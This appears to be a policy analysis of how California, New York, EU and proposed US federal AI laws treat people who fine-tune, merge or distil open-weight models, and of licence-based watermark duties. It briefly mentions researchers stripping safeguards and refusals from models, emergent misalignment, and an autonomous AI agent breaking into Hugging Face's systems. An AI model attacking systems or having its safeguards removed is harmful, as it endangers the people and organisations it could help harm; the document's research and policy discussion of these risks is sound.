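In its findings, the legislature explains that it kept the law narrow partly to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it accepts that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be necessary. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The department must consider how easily developers can tell in advance whether the law covers them and how easily outsiders can check.

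### Whose compute counts

SB 53's compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. By that count, the company in the running example has made a frontier model, because the base model took 1.2×10^26 FLOP and the company's training raised the total to about 1.56×10^26. The student has also made a frontier model, even though their fine-tuning hardly changed the total.

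Neither of them is a frontier developer, however, on the better reading of the Act. The definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The company used 3.6×10^25 FLOP, about a third of that. To reach the threshold, it would have to train on 41.7 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, which would cost roughly $208 million at the H100 prices used earlier. SB 1047 would have made it responsible at 12.5 trillion tokens.

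The rule about adding up compute is better read as a way to stop a developer from splitting its own training to stay under the threshold. If a company uses 8×10^25 FLOP to train a base model and another 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning, the rule takes it over the threshold. A lawyer could argue that the original run also counts towards a modifier's total, because the definition of a developer refers to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include this rule. But that reading would make the words about what the person has used redundant, and thousands of hobbyists would have to file incident reports with the state.

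The transparency duty applies when a frontier developer deploys a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model", and the Act does not limit this to the developer's own models. Google is already a frontier developer, so if it substantially modified another firm's open model and published the result, it would apparently owe a transparency report, though a hobbyist who published the same files would owe nothing.

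The original developer keeps some responsibility for what modifiers do. SB 53 counts making a model available for modification as deploying it, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from deployment. A large developer that publishes weights should therefore consider, in its assessments, what people could turn the model into. But unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no separate category for derivatives and doesn't require reasonable care over them. The developer must describe its approach and follow it.

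The incident rules don't suit open-weight models well. Unauthorised modification of the weights is a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury, but an open licence authorises modification. Harm from a derivative would therefore have to qualify under the separate category for catastrophic risks that have materialised, which generally means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.

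### New York's exemption for universities

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original text reached further than SB 53 by including some distilled models. It defined a frontier model as either one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes this definition and notes that the heavier duties fell only on developers who passed further cost thresholds.

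The distillation clause was meant to close the gap that the rival exploits. Training the rival's 20-billion-parameter model cost about $1.25 million, or about $9.6 million including the compute that generated its data, so the model might have qualified. But the rival itself would not have been a "large developer", because that required spending more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, and a firm that specialises in cheap distillation has no reason to spend that much. The clause would have covered the smaller models that the leading laboratories distil from their own large ones.

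Accredited colleges and universities were not large developers "to the extent" that they were engaged in academic research. The 2025 text also provided that if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the buyer took over its duties. People who downloaded an open model would not have taken on those duties, because a developer that publishes weights under a public licence keeps the copyright.

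Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as a substantial overhaul that closely tracks California's law. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the agreement with the governor replaced the compute-cost thresholds for developers with a $500 million revenue threshold.

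The amended RAISE Act still exempts universities. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the exemption now also covers the Empire AI Consortium and Institute, a state-backed project that provides shared computing power to New York's universities. The amended Act counts affiliates' revenue, as SB 53 does, and adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run.

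The amended RAISE Act seems to have dropped the distillation clause. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, gives a definition of a frontier model based on computing power, like California's. It is less clear whether the transfer clause remains. The amended Act defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, so the buyer of a finished model would have no duties unless that clause is still in force.

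For now the university exemption has little effect, because a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $200 million and few academic groups could pay for one. It would matter more if the state lowered the threshold, or if a court counted the base model's compute towards the modifier's total. The exemption would then protect a professor who fine-tuned a frontier model for a paper, but perhaps not a student who did the work at a university and uploaded the model under a personal username.

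An exemption for accredited colleges would also miss much of the research it is presumably meant to protect. It would exclude non-profits such as EleutherAI, which led the *Deep Ignorance* work on filtering training data, and Palisade Research, where Volkov removed the safeguards from Llama 3. An exemption based on activity would include them, but officials would then have to decide what counts as research. Accreditation is much easier to check, which also makes it easier for a large developer to use an exempt body as a front.

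### Open-source release in the EU

The EU's main exemption depends on how a provider releases its model, so a giant company can claim it as easily as a hobbyist. Under Article 53(2) of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model need not write technical documentation for the authorities or an information pack for companies that build on the model. A provider outside the EU need not appoint a representative there either. To qualify, a provider must meet four conditions:

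- Its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model.
- It publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.
- It does not monetise the model.
- The model does not carry systemic risk.

The provider must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Publishing the weights shows how a model is built, which is most of what the documentation would contain, but reveals very little about the books, websites and images the model learned from, so legislators kept these two duties to protect copyright holders.

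Monetising covers more than charging for a download. Under the Act's recitals, it includes providing paid technical support and other services related to the model, and collecting users' personal data for most purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. In its guidelines, the Commission treats a model as monetised if a developer gives it free to academics but charges companies, or makes people buy support to get it. Optional support is acceptable. Putting a model on an open repository does not count as monetising it.

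The licence condition excludes many models that people loosely call open source. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use, limits the model to research or imposes extra terms on users above a certain size. Meta's Llama licences do not qualify because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for permission. A licence can still qualify if it requires users to credit the developer or to keep the same licence on derivatives.

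These conditions have some perverse results for small publishers. A hobbyist who merged two small models, one of which forbade commercial use, could not use the exemption because the merge could not be offered under a qualifying licence. Alibaba, however, can use it for any of its many permissively licensed models that fall below the systemic-risk threshold. The problem affects few hobbyists, because the one-third rule means that hardly any of them are providers.

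The open-source exemption does not help the student, the hobbyist or the company. All three started from a base model with systemic risk, so either they are not providers or they are providers of a systemic-risk model and must meet every duty. The rival would benefit if its distilled model stayed below the systemic-risk threshold, because a permissive licence would then reduce its main duties from four to two.

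### Research and small firms in the EU

The AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory can therefore strip the safeguards from a model, measure the effect and write up the results without becoming a provider, however much compute it uses.

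Publishing the modified weights is harder to classify. A research group may make a model purely for science, but once the files are on a public hub, anyone can use them for any purpose. A provider's duties apply only to commercial uploads, and a doctoral student's upload normally isn't commercial. A university that publishes a model jointly with a company, or to attract customers for a spin-out, has a weaker claim to exemption. Consultations on the Act have shown demand for guidance on how the research exemptions work in practice.

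Most of the relief the Act offers small companies concerns AI systems rather than models, and the Digital Omnibus continued this pattern. Its final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extends several measures for small and medium-sized enterprises to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the usual definition but have fewer than 750 staff. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the benefits simplified templates for technical documentation, which the bodies that certify high-risk products must accept.

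Those templates help a firm that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, but not a firm that has become the provider of a general-purpose model by retraining one. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from ACT, a trade group for small technology companies, likewise presents the changes as an answer to members' complaints that the high-risk duties were disproportionate. Small model providers have only a recital that calls for simplified ways to comply. The rule that a small firm faces the lower of two maximum fines does not apply to them either, because it covers a different article.

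### The federal proposals

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced the main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold as the state laws but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue, each totaled over 36 months and including affiliates.

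| Tier | Gross revenues over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published risk framework, registration and a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

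Counting spending was an improvement on SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, had argued that frontier rules should depend mainly on the organisation developing the models, and suggested its yearly spending on AI research or compute as the trigger. But the bill requires a developer to pass both tests, so a start-up that spent $3 billion on training but earned less than $50 million would stay in the bottom tier, as would any university that trained a frontier model. Neither the bill's definitions nor the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) contains an exemption for universities.

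The bill is less clear than California's SB 53 about people who modify existing models. Both count the compute for the original training run and for later changes, in nearly the same words. But the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications", and it omits SB 53's reference to the compute that the person has used. Read literally, this definition covers a student who spends $100 fine-tuning a frontier model, because fine-tuning is training and the total includes the original run. The student could then owe a transparency report and face fines of up to $1 million a day.

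The sponsors almost certainly didn't intend that, and a court would probably avoid it. Restoring California's phrase would settle the matter. The bill's definition of a "substantial modification" also has a drafting problem. It covers a significant change in how a model "is deployed" that makes a new risk assessment necessary, and one of its examples is releasing a model's weights. A developer that had sold access to a model for a year would therefore need a new transparency report before publishing the weights. That rule is useful because publication removes most of the developer's control. But the definition is a poor fit for retraining by someone else, which changes the model and not how it is deployed. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write detailed criteria, which could resolve some of this.

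Two other provisions would make it hard to regulate small publishers later. The department could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the rules to small developers if their models became dangerous. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The sponsors name SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws they have in mind. A state probably could not require people who modify frontier models to report serious incidents, even though the federal law would not cover those people.

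The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the orders apply to a "frontier developer's" development, deployment or use. If the danger came from a small publisher's derivative, the Secretary might be able to order only the original developer to act. That developer could stop distributing the base model but could not withdraw copies already downloaded.

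Anthropic's rival draft, which Politico published in October, sets a lower compute threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, expects it to eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A training run of that size costs about $21 million at the H100 prices above, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

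Whether Sacks is right depends on the draft's other conditions. The policy framework behind it also limits its rules to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, a blog essay critical of such rules. If the draft keeps that condition, it will cover start-ups only once they have become large businesses. The company in the example, at 3.6×10^25 FLOP, would exceed the compute threshold and would have duties under the draft if its revenue were also high enough. Among American laws and proposals since SB 1047, only this draft is likely to cover such a modifier.

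Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* treats distillation as an attack on the original developer and recommends that the developer have a way to report it to the government. That protects the owner of a closed model from people who copy its abilities, but it does not address a rival who distils a model that anyone may download.

The argument over Anthropic's draft has been about other issues. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises it for letting evaluators certify themselves, making dangerous models hard to block and overriding state laws. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to criticisms about state laws, model blocking, risk thresholds and how the rules would be updated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length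 and finds it inadequate. Cimino said that the draft preserves state common law on liability, so an injured person could still sue a careless modifier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has promised to revise the text. The company could still add a rule for derivatives.

### The student, the hobbyist and the company

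| Rule | The student | The hobbyist | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No duties | No duties | No duties, because its own compute is under 10^26 FLOP |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No duties | No duties | Probably no duties, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act | No duties | Probably no duties | None if it can estimate the base model's compute, otherwise all the duties for a systemic-risk model |
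| FRONTIER Act | Probably no duties | Probably no duties | Probably no duties |
| Anthropic's framework | No duties | No duties | Duties if it earns more than $500 million a year |

The exemptions account for almost none of these results. In New York the student would be outside the law with or without the clause on universities. In Europe the student's model is below the one-third line, and the open-source exemption never comes into it. The company escapes SB 53 because of the compute it used, so it could earn $10 billion a year and still owe nothing. (If it had already trained a frontier model of its own, it would owe a transparency report for this one.)

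The exemptions would matter if a legislature decided that anyone who modifies a frontier model is a frontier developer. Under SB 53's tiers, the student and the hobbyist would have to publish the short transparency report and report incidents, but would not need a risk framework. New York would exempt the student, if the work counted as the university's, but not the hobbyist, even if their models were equally harmless. For the same model, the company would have about the same duties as the hobbyist if its revenue were $400 million, but would need a full framework for managing catastrophic risk if its revenue were $600 million.

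### The case for sparing small publishers

The best argument for these exemptions is that many compliance costs are fixed. A risk assessment takes roughly the same work for a student who spent $100 on training as for a company that spent $75 million. If an outside evaluation cost $50,000, a hypothetical but modest figure, it would add less than 0.1% to the company's costs but multiply the student's by about 500, and the student would not publish.

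There is little good data on what compliance costs. Lawmakers have set revenue thresholds at $500 million and $50 million with little public evidence that either figure is the point where a developer can afford to comply. Cost estimates for high-risk systems would help only a little, because certifying a recruitment tool involves different work from testing whether a language model can help someone make a weapon.

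Besides money, testing whether a model gives useful help with biological weapons takes specialists, secure facilities and questions that are themselves dangerous to circulate. Few universities could repeat OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, and it would be unwise to encourage thousands of hobbyists to try. If everyone had to run such tests, most could not do so properly, and the requirement would probably produce forms that nobody reads.

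Requiring approval or a waiting period for each research model would also slow safety work that regulators rely on. Researchers learned how easily fine-tuning removes a model's refusals by doing it, and they found emergent misalignment by training models that misbehaved. Other groups need those models to check the results and look for remedies. This need doesn't justify releasing every such model to the public. Releasing a weak model carries little danger, but a research group that has stripped the safeguards from a very capable one could share it with named colleagues and publish the findings.

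Large companies may also gain from rules that only they can afford to follow. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* supports this worry with an incident in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company had more than 17,000 events from the attack to analyse. Commercial models refused to do it, so Hugging Face ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours. The incident is good evidence that defenders benefit from open weights, but it is less relevant to whether people who modify the weights should owe any duties, since a defender who fine-tunes a model for private use isn't publishing anything.

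There have also been political reasons for exemptions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills and international rules, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. SB 53 passed a year after the SB 1047 veto, with support from some of the companies it covers. Imposing obligations on thousands of small publishers would have created new opponents.

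### Why size is a poor measure of risk

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it approved of the exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies partly because these companies are "less likely to develop powerful models". That is true of training from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars at the frontier, but not of derivatives, because a modifier starts with someone else's powerful model. Removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, for example, costs about $1,200. A publisher's revenue indicates how much testing it can pay for but almost nothing about what its model can do.

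A small publisher can even pose a greater risk than a large one. A large company has a reputation to protect, lawyers who worry about liability and customers who complain when a model misbehaves, while an anonymous uploader has none of these. If both publish a version of the same capable model without its safeguards, the company is easier to regulate and more likely to have noticed the problem, but the uploader's files are just as dangerous once people have copied them.

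A small publisher can have a large audience. The three repackaging groups that Longpre and colleagues identified train no base models, but they accounted for more than a fifth of downloads of recent models. A revenue test would exempt a volunteer group whose files millions of people use, while still covering a large firm's experiment that nobody downloads. Download counts would measure reach better, but a publisher cannot know them in advance, and a determined attacker needs only one copy to misuse a model.

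Legislators still need not impose the large developers' duties on everyone, because most derivatives add very little risk and people who intend harm will ignore the rules. Exemptions are hardest to defend when a very capable model's safety depends on refusals that anyone can remove, because an exempt publisher can then undo the only protection the covered developer provided.

Part of the difficulty comes from treating an exemption as all or nothing. Hobbyists can't run a serious evaluation for biological weapons, but they can say which models went into a merge and whether anyone checked that the result still refuses dangerous requests. SB 53's basic transparency report already takes about as little work, and a legislature could require something similar from anyone who modifies the most capable models, without requiring them to test anything. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the management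 scholar Matthias Holweg have proposed simplified compliance for modifiers along these general lines.

Such a report would not stop the student's model from answering dangerous questions. But the next person to build on the model would learn from the report that the safeguards might be gone, which no one could tell from the publisher's revenue or university status.

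## California's AI Transparency Act and duties passed on by licence

A short report on a modified model is useful only if it reaches the next person who builds on the model. California has tried to use model licences to pass on a more demanding duty, which is to keep a safeguard working. Its AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires AI-generated images, video and audio to carry a hidden mark of their origin. The Act targets deepfakes, not weapons or hacking, and doesn't cover text. But the same legal problem arises with any safeguard that people can remove from a downloaded model, and the legislature has now tried twice to solve it.

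### The 2024 law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) applied to "covered providers". A covered provider was anyone who created, coded or otherwise produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. The Build, a blog for engineers, estimates that perhaps a dozen companies were that large. Each had to do the following:

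- offer a free tool for checking whether its system had made or altered a piece of content
- give users the option of adding a visible label
- put a hidden mark, which the Act calls a latent disclosure, in all the images, video and audio its system created

The mark had to include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. It also had to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible.

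A developer can store this information in a signed record attached to the file or hide it in the pixels or sound. Separate software often adds the mark, so someone running the model on their own machine can skip that step. The legislature tried to prevent this by making providers that licensed their systems require licensees, by contract, to keep the system's ability to add the mark. If a provider learned that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

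A provider that broke the law owed $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a new violation. One that did nothing for 30 days after the 96-hour deadline would have owed $150,000. The state's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel could sue. A court could order a licensee who ignored a revocation to stop and to pay the other side's legal costs, but could not impose a fine. The Act was due to take effect in January 2026, but the California Legislature's *AB 853* (2025) postponed it to August 2026.

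### Why open licences don't fit

Revocation works well when a provider sells access to a model on its own servers, because the provider can close the customer's account. If someone has downloaded the weights, the provider would have to find that person and sue to enforce the revocation.

Many open-weight developers have also given up the right to revoke their licences. Apache 2.0, one of the most common licences for open models, describes its copyright permission as perpetual and irrevocable. The MIT licence doesn't use those words, but it has no term that lets a developer withdraw permission from someone who has followed its conditions. Companies build on open software because they know its author can't later withdraw permission to use it.

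The provider usually doesn't know who its licensees are, because open licences generally extend to everyone who receives a copy. If a hobbyist downloads a model from a volunteer who repackaged it, the hobbyist holds a licence from the original developer, even if neither knows of the other. Revoking the volunteer's licence would not affect the hobbyist's.

### The dispute over SB 1000

Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the 2024 Act, introduced SB 1000 in 2026 to revise it. The licence rule changed several times across versions of the bill (CalMatters, 2026). An early draft cut the deadline for revoking a licence from 96 hours to 48.

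On 9 June, Becker raised the deadline to 72 hours and narrowed the duty. Providers would have to act only against an "identifiable" licensee, and the bill now stated that they need not monitor or investigate what licensees do. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for a hearing a week later, describes these changes as a way to make the bill compatible with common licensing practices and lists no opponents. TechNet, a technology industry group, supported the bill with reservations, including that developers still had to police what happened downstream.

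Later that month, Microsoft's code-hosting site GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs argued in a joint letter that mandatory revocation conflicted with open licences. They said it was also unnecessary, because the law already applied directly to anyone who modified and deployed a system. They proposed following the EU's code of practice on transparency instead, under which an open-source developer need only use its documentation to tell downstream users about good practice.

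Kühn (2026) makes three main arguments in the best-known reply, *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, published by the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free software.

The first argument is that the dispute is moot because no widely used generative AI system is free software. That is a fair description of the large chatbot services, but the Act concerns images, video and audio. Black Forest Labs has released the weights of its image model FLUX.1 schnell under Apache 2.0, and Alibaba has done the same with Qwen-Image. Some may argue that weights alone are not free software, but the licence is just as hard to revoke.

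Kühn also points out that permissive licences such as MIT allow people to add terms when they pass the software on, so a developer could publish a model under the MIT licence plus a duty to keep the mark. But the result would no longer be the MIT licence, and the added duty would not bind people who already had copies under the old licence. The June text would in effect have stopped developers from using the standard open licences for new image models, which is close to what the coalition said.

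The third argument concerns the GPL, a family of licences that require modified versions to stay under the same terms. Open source already has a form of termination, since the GPL ends automatically for anyone who breaks its terms. But breaking a state's law on deepfakes doesn't end it, and people further down the chain normally keep their rights when someone else's licence ends. On Kühn's reading, if outside obligations make it impossible to comply with the GPL, everyone in the chain must stop distributing the software. That resolves the legal conflict but would do little to reassure the developers who raised it.

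WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, accepted Kühn's analysis and urged the legislature to keep mandatory termination. It argued that a provider's own compliance protects nobody once a licensee has removed the marks, and that termination is then "the only tool available". But WITNESS overlooked another part of the bill, which made modifiers responsible for marking content themselves. The attorney general could therefore sue a modifier even if the provider had not revoked the licence.

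WITNESS sent its letter on 17 August, when the bill still included mandatory termination. The legislature removed that requirement before the session closed at the end of the month. Governor Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September, and it took effect the same day.

### What the law now requires

| Version | What triggers the provider's duty | Deadline | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|
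| 2024 Act | It knows a licensee removed the ability to add marks | 96 hours | Revoke the licence |
| SB 1000 before 9 June 2026 | The same | 48 hours | Revoke the licence |
| SB 1000 from 9 June | It knows an identifiable licensee's changes broke the law's requirements | 72 hours | Terminate the licensee's permission |
| SB 1000 as enacted | The same | 72 hours | Terminate the permission, or notify the licensee |

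When providers grant a licence, they now only have to tell licensees about their obligations under the Act, rather than write the duty into the licence. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new arrangement as a process of notice, remediation and reporting.

Suppose an image-model developer learns at noon on a Monday that a named company has published a version of its model without the marks. If the developer chooses to send a notice, it must do so by noon on Thursday. The company then has 96 hours from receiving the notice to restore the marks or to stop using and distributing every copy, and to tell the developer which it has done. If the company doesn't reply, or replies that it has done neither, the developer must report the company to the attorney general.

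A developer can comply by sending a notice, without withdrawing anyone's permission, which removes the conflict with Apache 2.0. The duty to fix or remove the model comes from the statute. An irrevocable licence protects the company from a copyright claim by the developer, but not from state law.

The $5,000 fine now applies to any "violator", so a licensee who ignores a notice can owe it. The rule that each day is a new violation names providers but not licensees. A licensee who publishes the modified model is also a provider under the new definition, so daily fines can still apply. A licensee who received a notice and kept using the model privately might owe only a single fine.

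*California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's announcement of the signing, presents the new text as strengthening the Act. The Act does now cover more people. Its licence rule is weaker than before, but more likely to work.

### Everyone who modifies a model is now a provider

SB 1000 removed the one-million-user threshold. A covered provider is now anyone who creates, codes or otherwise produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. According to the Senate's analyses, the change was meant to ensure that the duties also applied to people who download and modify open-source systems.

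SB 53 and the RAISE Act take the opposite approach and impose no duties on small publishers. If the base model in the running example generated images, all four publishers would probably be covered. The student, the hobbyist and the company would have to make sure that their models marked their output. The rival would have the same duty, because the definition doesn't depend on whether a model descends from another.

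Becker justified the change by saying that adding marks costs little compared with developing a model. That comparison holds for a company that trained a model from scratch, but not for the hobbyist. The legislature reduced the burden by letting providers direct users to someone else's checking tool, which The Build calls the bill's most important concession to small providers. But the link must be easy to find in the system's user interface, and a file of weights alone has no interface.

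It is also unclear how much someone must change a model to "produce" a system. The Act lists minor modifications to images and recordings that don't need a new mark, such as cropping and file format conversion, but has no equivalent list for models. A volunteer who only quantises an image model could argue that they have repackaged a system and not produced one, and a court might agree.

A larger uncertainty for open weights is whether developers can comply. The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", except where this isn't technically feasible. The Build argues that nobody can meet this standard when users hold the weights and can patch out the marking step, so either the exception cancels the requirement for open models or publishing them in California is illegal. A less drastic reading is that the standard applies to the mark in a finished image, not to the software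 that adds it. Under this reading, a developer could comply by publishing a model that makes durable marks by default, even if a determined user could switch them off. A user who published the altered version would then be the one breaking the law.

### Licences that restrict use

Some developers tried to bind later recipients through their licences before any law required it. Under Meta's licences for recent Llama models, anyone who distributes a derivative must include a copy of the licence, display the words "Built with Llama" and begin the derivative's name with "Llama". They must also follow Meta's acceptable-use policy, which forbids uses such as developing weapons. Meta can terminate the licence of anyone who breaks these terms, and the licensee must then delete the model.

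Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, work in a similar way. The BigScience research collaboration wrote one for its language model BLOOM, and the first public versions of the image model Stable Diffusion came with another. Anyone who modifies the model must copy the list of forbidden uses, as enforceable terms, into any agreement under which they pass on the model or a derivative. Under these licences, derivatives include models made by distillation, which SB 1047 and the EU's one-third rule do not cover.

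How far a developer can enforce a licence depends partly on whether copyright protects model weights, which a computer produces during training. That question is unsettled. If copyright doesn't protect weights, a licence is only a contract, and someone who got the files from a third party without accepting any terms may not be bound by it. A statute such as SB 1000 avoids this problem because it binds people whether or not they agreed.

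The evidence on whether modifiers keep these terms is discouraging. Laufer and colleagues found licence changes in 15% of cases. Not all of these changes broke a rule, since permissive licences let people use other terms for their own versions. But the other 85% aren't strong evidence of care, because keeping a permissive licence takes no effort.

Developers seem to drop licence terms more often when they build a model into a product. *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, a 2025 audit of 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects by Jewitt and colleagues, traced licences from models into the applications that used them. In 35.5% of cases, the application's developers had dropped restrictive clauses and released the result under permissive terms. Many probably did so without reading the model's licence.

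Both studies measured how models were labelled, not how people used them. Users of a derivative that keeps the whole text of a RAIL licence can still ignore its list of forbidden uses, and a model with the wrong label may never harm anyone. But when a model is wrongly labelled "MIT", the next person to modify it has no reason to suspect that the original developer imposed any conditions, so every later version is likely to omit them too.

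### Knowledge and control

In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) draws on California's recent debates to argue for the general principle that a person's duties should reflect their "actual knowledge and control". Slater also argues that developers should not have a broad duty to monitor and control what others do. Legislators often assume that one company makes a product and controls what happens to it afterwards, which is seldom true of open-source projects.

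His main example is a 2025 California law that requires makers of operating systems to ask users' ages and pass the answers to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may not have user accounts. After they objected, legislators revised the law to exclude anyone who distributes an operating system under terms that let people copy, redistribute and modify it. The rules still apply to companies that have the accounts.

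SB 1000 fits the principle well. It puts the main duty on the modifier, who decides whether the model keeps its marks. The original developer has to act only when it knows about a particular violation by someone it can identify, which is more realistic than requiring developers to recall files from people they don't know.

But a developer's knowledge depends partly on how hard it looks. If it searches model hubs for altered versions of its model, it will find some, and each discovery starts a 72-hour deadline backed by fines. It can avoid these deadlines by never searching. To reduce this problem without requiring monitoring, the legislature could have let anyone who found a stripped model start the deadline by notifying the developer. Under a similar rule in American copyright law, a website that hosts other people's uploads must generally remove infringing material after the owner sends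 a notice, or risk liability.

A developer that publishes weights chooses to give up control of the model. If its duties shrank to match, it could escape them by publishing. Slater doesn't argue that they should shrink, and he accepts that open developers can test and document their models. The developer's duties should therefore come mostly before release, as they would have under SB 1047. The developer of a popular model can be almost certain that somebody will remove a safeguard, even if it doesn't know who.

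### The anonymous modifier

The principle doesn't work well when the person with knowledge and control is anonymous. Suppose an uploader known only by a username publishes an image model that doesn't mark its output. The uploader is a covered provider and owes $5,000 a day, but the attorney general has nobody to sue. The original developer has no duty to terminate or notify, because it can't identify the licensee. The Act doesn't define "identifiable", so it's unclear whether a username that can receive messages is enough.

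The people the Act is meant to stop are also the most likely to hide. The Assembly committee's analysis describes websites that use open-source models to turn ordinary photographs, some of schoolchildren, into fake nudes. People visited such sites more than 200 million times in the first half of 2024. The operators are already breaking more serious laws, so a notice about missing marks would make little difference to them.

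Other people in the chain may be easier to find than the anonymous uploader. Someone who builds a public website around the uploader's model probably produces a generative AI system too, and would have to add the marks. TechInformed reports that sites hosting models will have their own duties from 1 January 2027. But a person who downloads the model and makes images at home isn't offering a system to the public, so the duties to add marks don't apply.

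This gap is tolerable for marks on images, because checking for marks is still useful if most generated images carry them. A safeguard against helping with biological weapons is different, because a single anonymous copy of the model without it could be enough for a disaster. If a legislature relied on duties passed down the chain to control that kind of risk, it would depend on the person in the chain who is hardest to reach.

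### What a release mandate could borrow

Documents are much easier to pass on than safeguards, and a duty to pass them on is easier to enforce because someone only has to check whether the document is on the page where the model is published. To enforce a duty to keep a safeguard, someone has to test the modified model, identify whoever changed it and have the power to make them stop.

Open licences already contain duties of this kind. The MIT licence requires people to keep its copyright notice, and Apache 2.0 also requires them to keep the contents of any notice file and mark the files they have changed. These conditions are widely accepted as compatible with open source. A release mandate could require the original developer to publish a similar file containing its test results, a description of the model's safeguards, and how those safeguards held up under fine-tuning. Modifiers would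 have to keep the file and add a short report of their own. SB 1000's duty to tell licensees about their obligations is a small version of this, because the only practical way for an open-weight developer to comply is to include a notice with the model.

Some modifiers would drop the file, as they drop licence terms now. This would be easier to repair than a lost safeguard, because anyone who knew the parent model could retrieve the original file and reattach it. A greater danger is that people would pass on old results as if they still applied. If the student copied the original developer's safety scores into the file for a model that no longer refused harmful requests, the file would do more harm than having none. Modifiers should therefore report which tests they have repeated since changing the model, even if they have repeated none.

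## Proposals to judge a modification by its risk

Most modifiers could report which tests they have repeated, but some changes are serious enough to require more than a report, and legislators need a way to identify them. Measuring compute misses many of these changes, so researchers have proposed judging a modification by how differently the modified model behaves, what new dangers it creates, and whether the modifier had reason to expect those dangers.

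### How product law treats altered products

European product law already judges modifications by their risk. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that under the Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. Under a similar test in the AI Act, a high-risk system counts as new and needs a new assessment if a change that the provider did not plan for alters the system's purpose or affects its compliance with the Act.

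Providers can avoid repeated assessments under the AI Act by describing planned changes in advance. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) compares this with a more detailed version in American medical-device law. The Food and Drug Administration can authorise a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then retrain the device's software without a new application if it follows the plan and the result meets criteria fixed beforehand.

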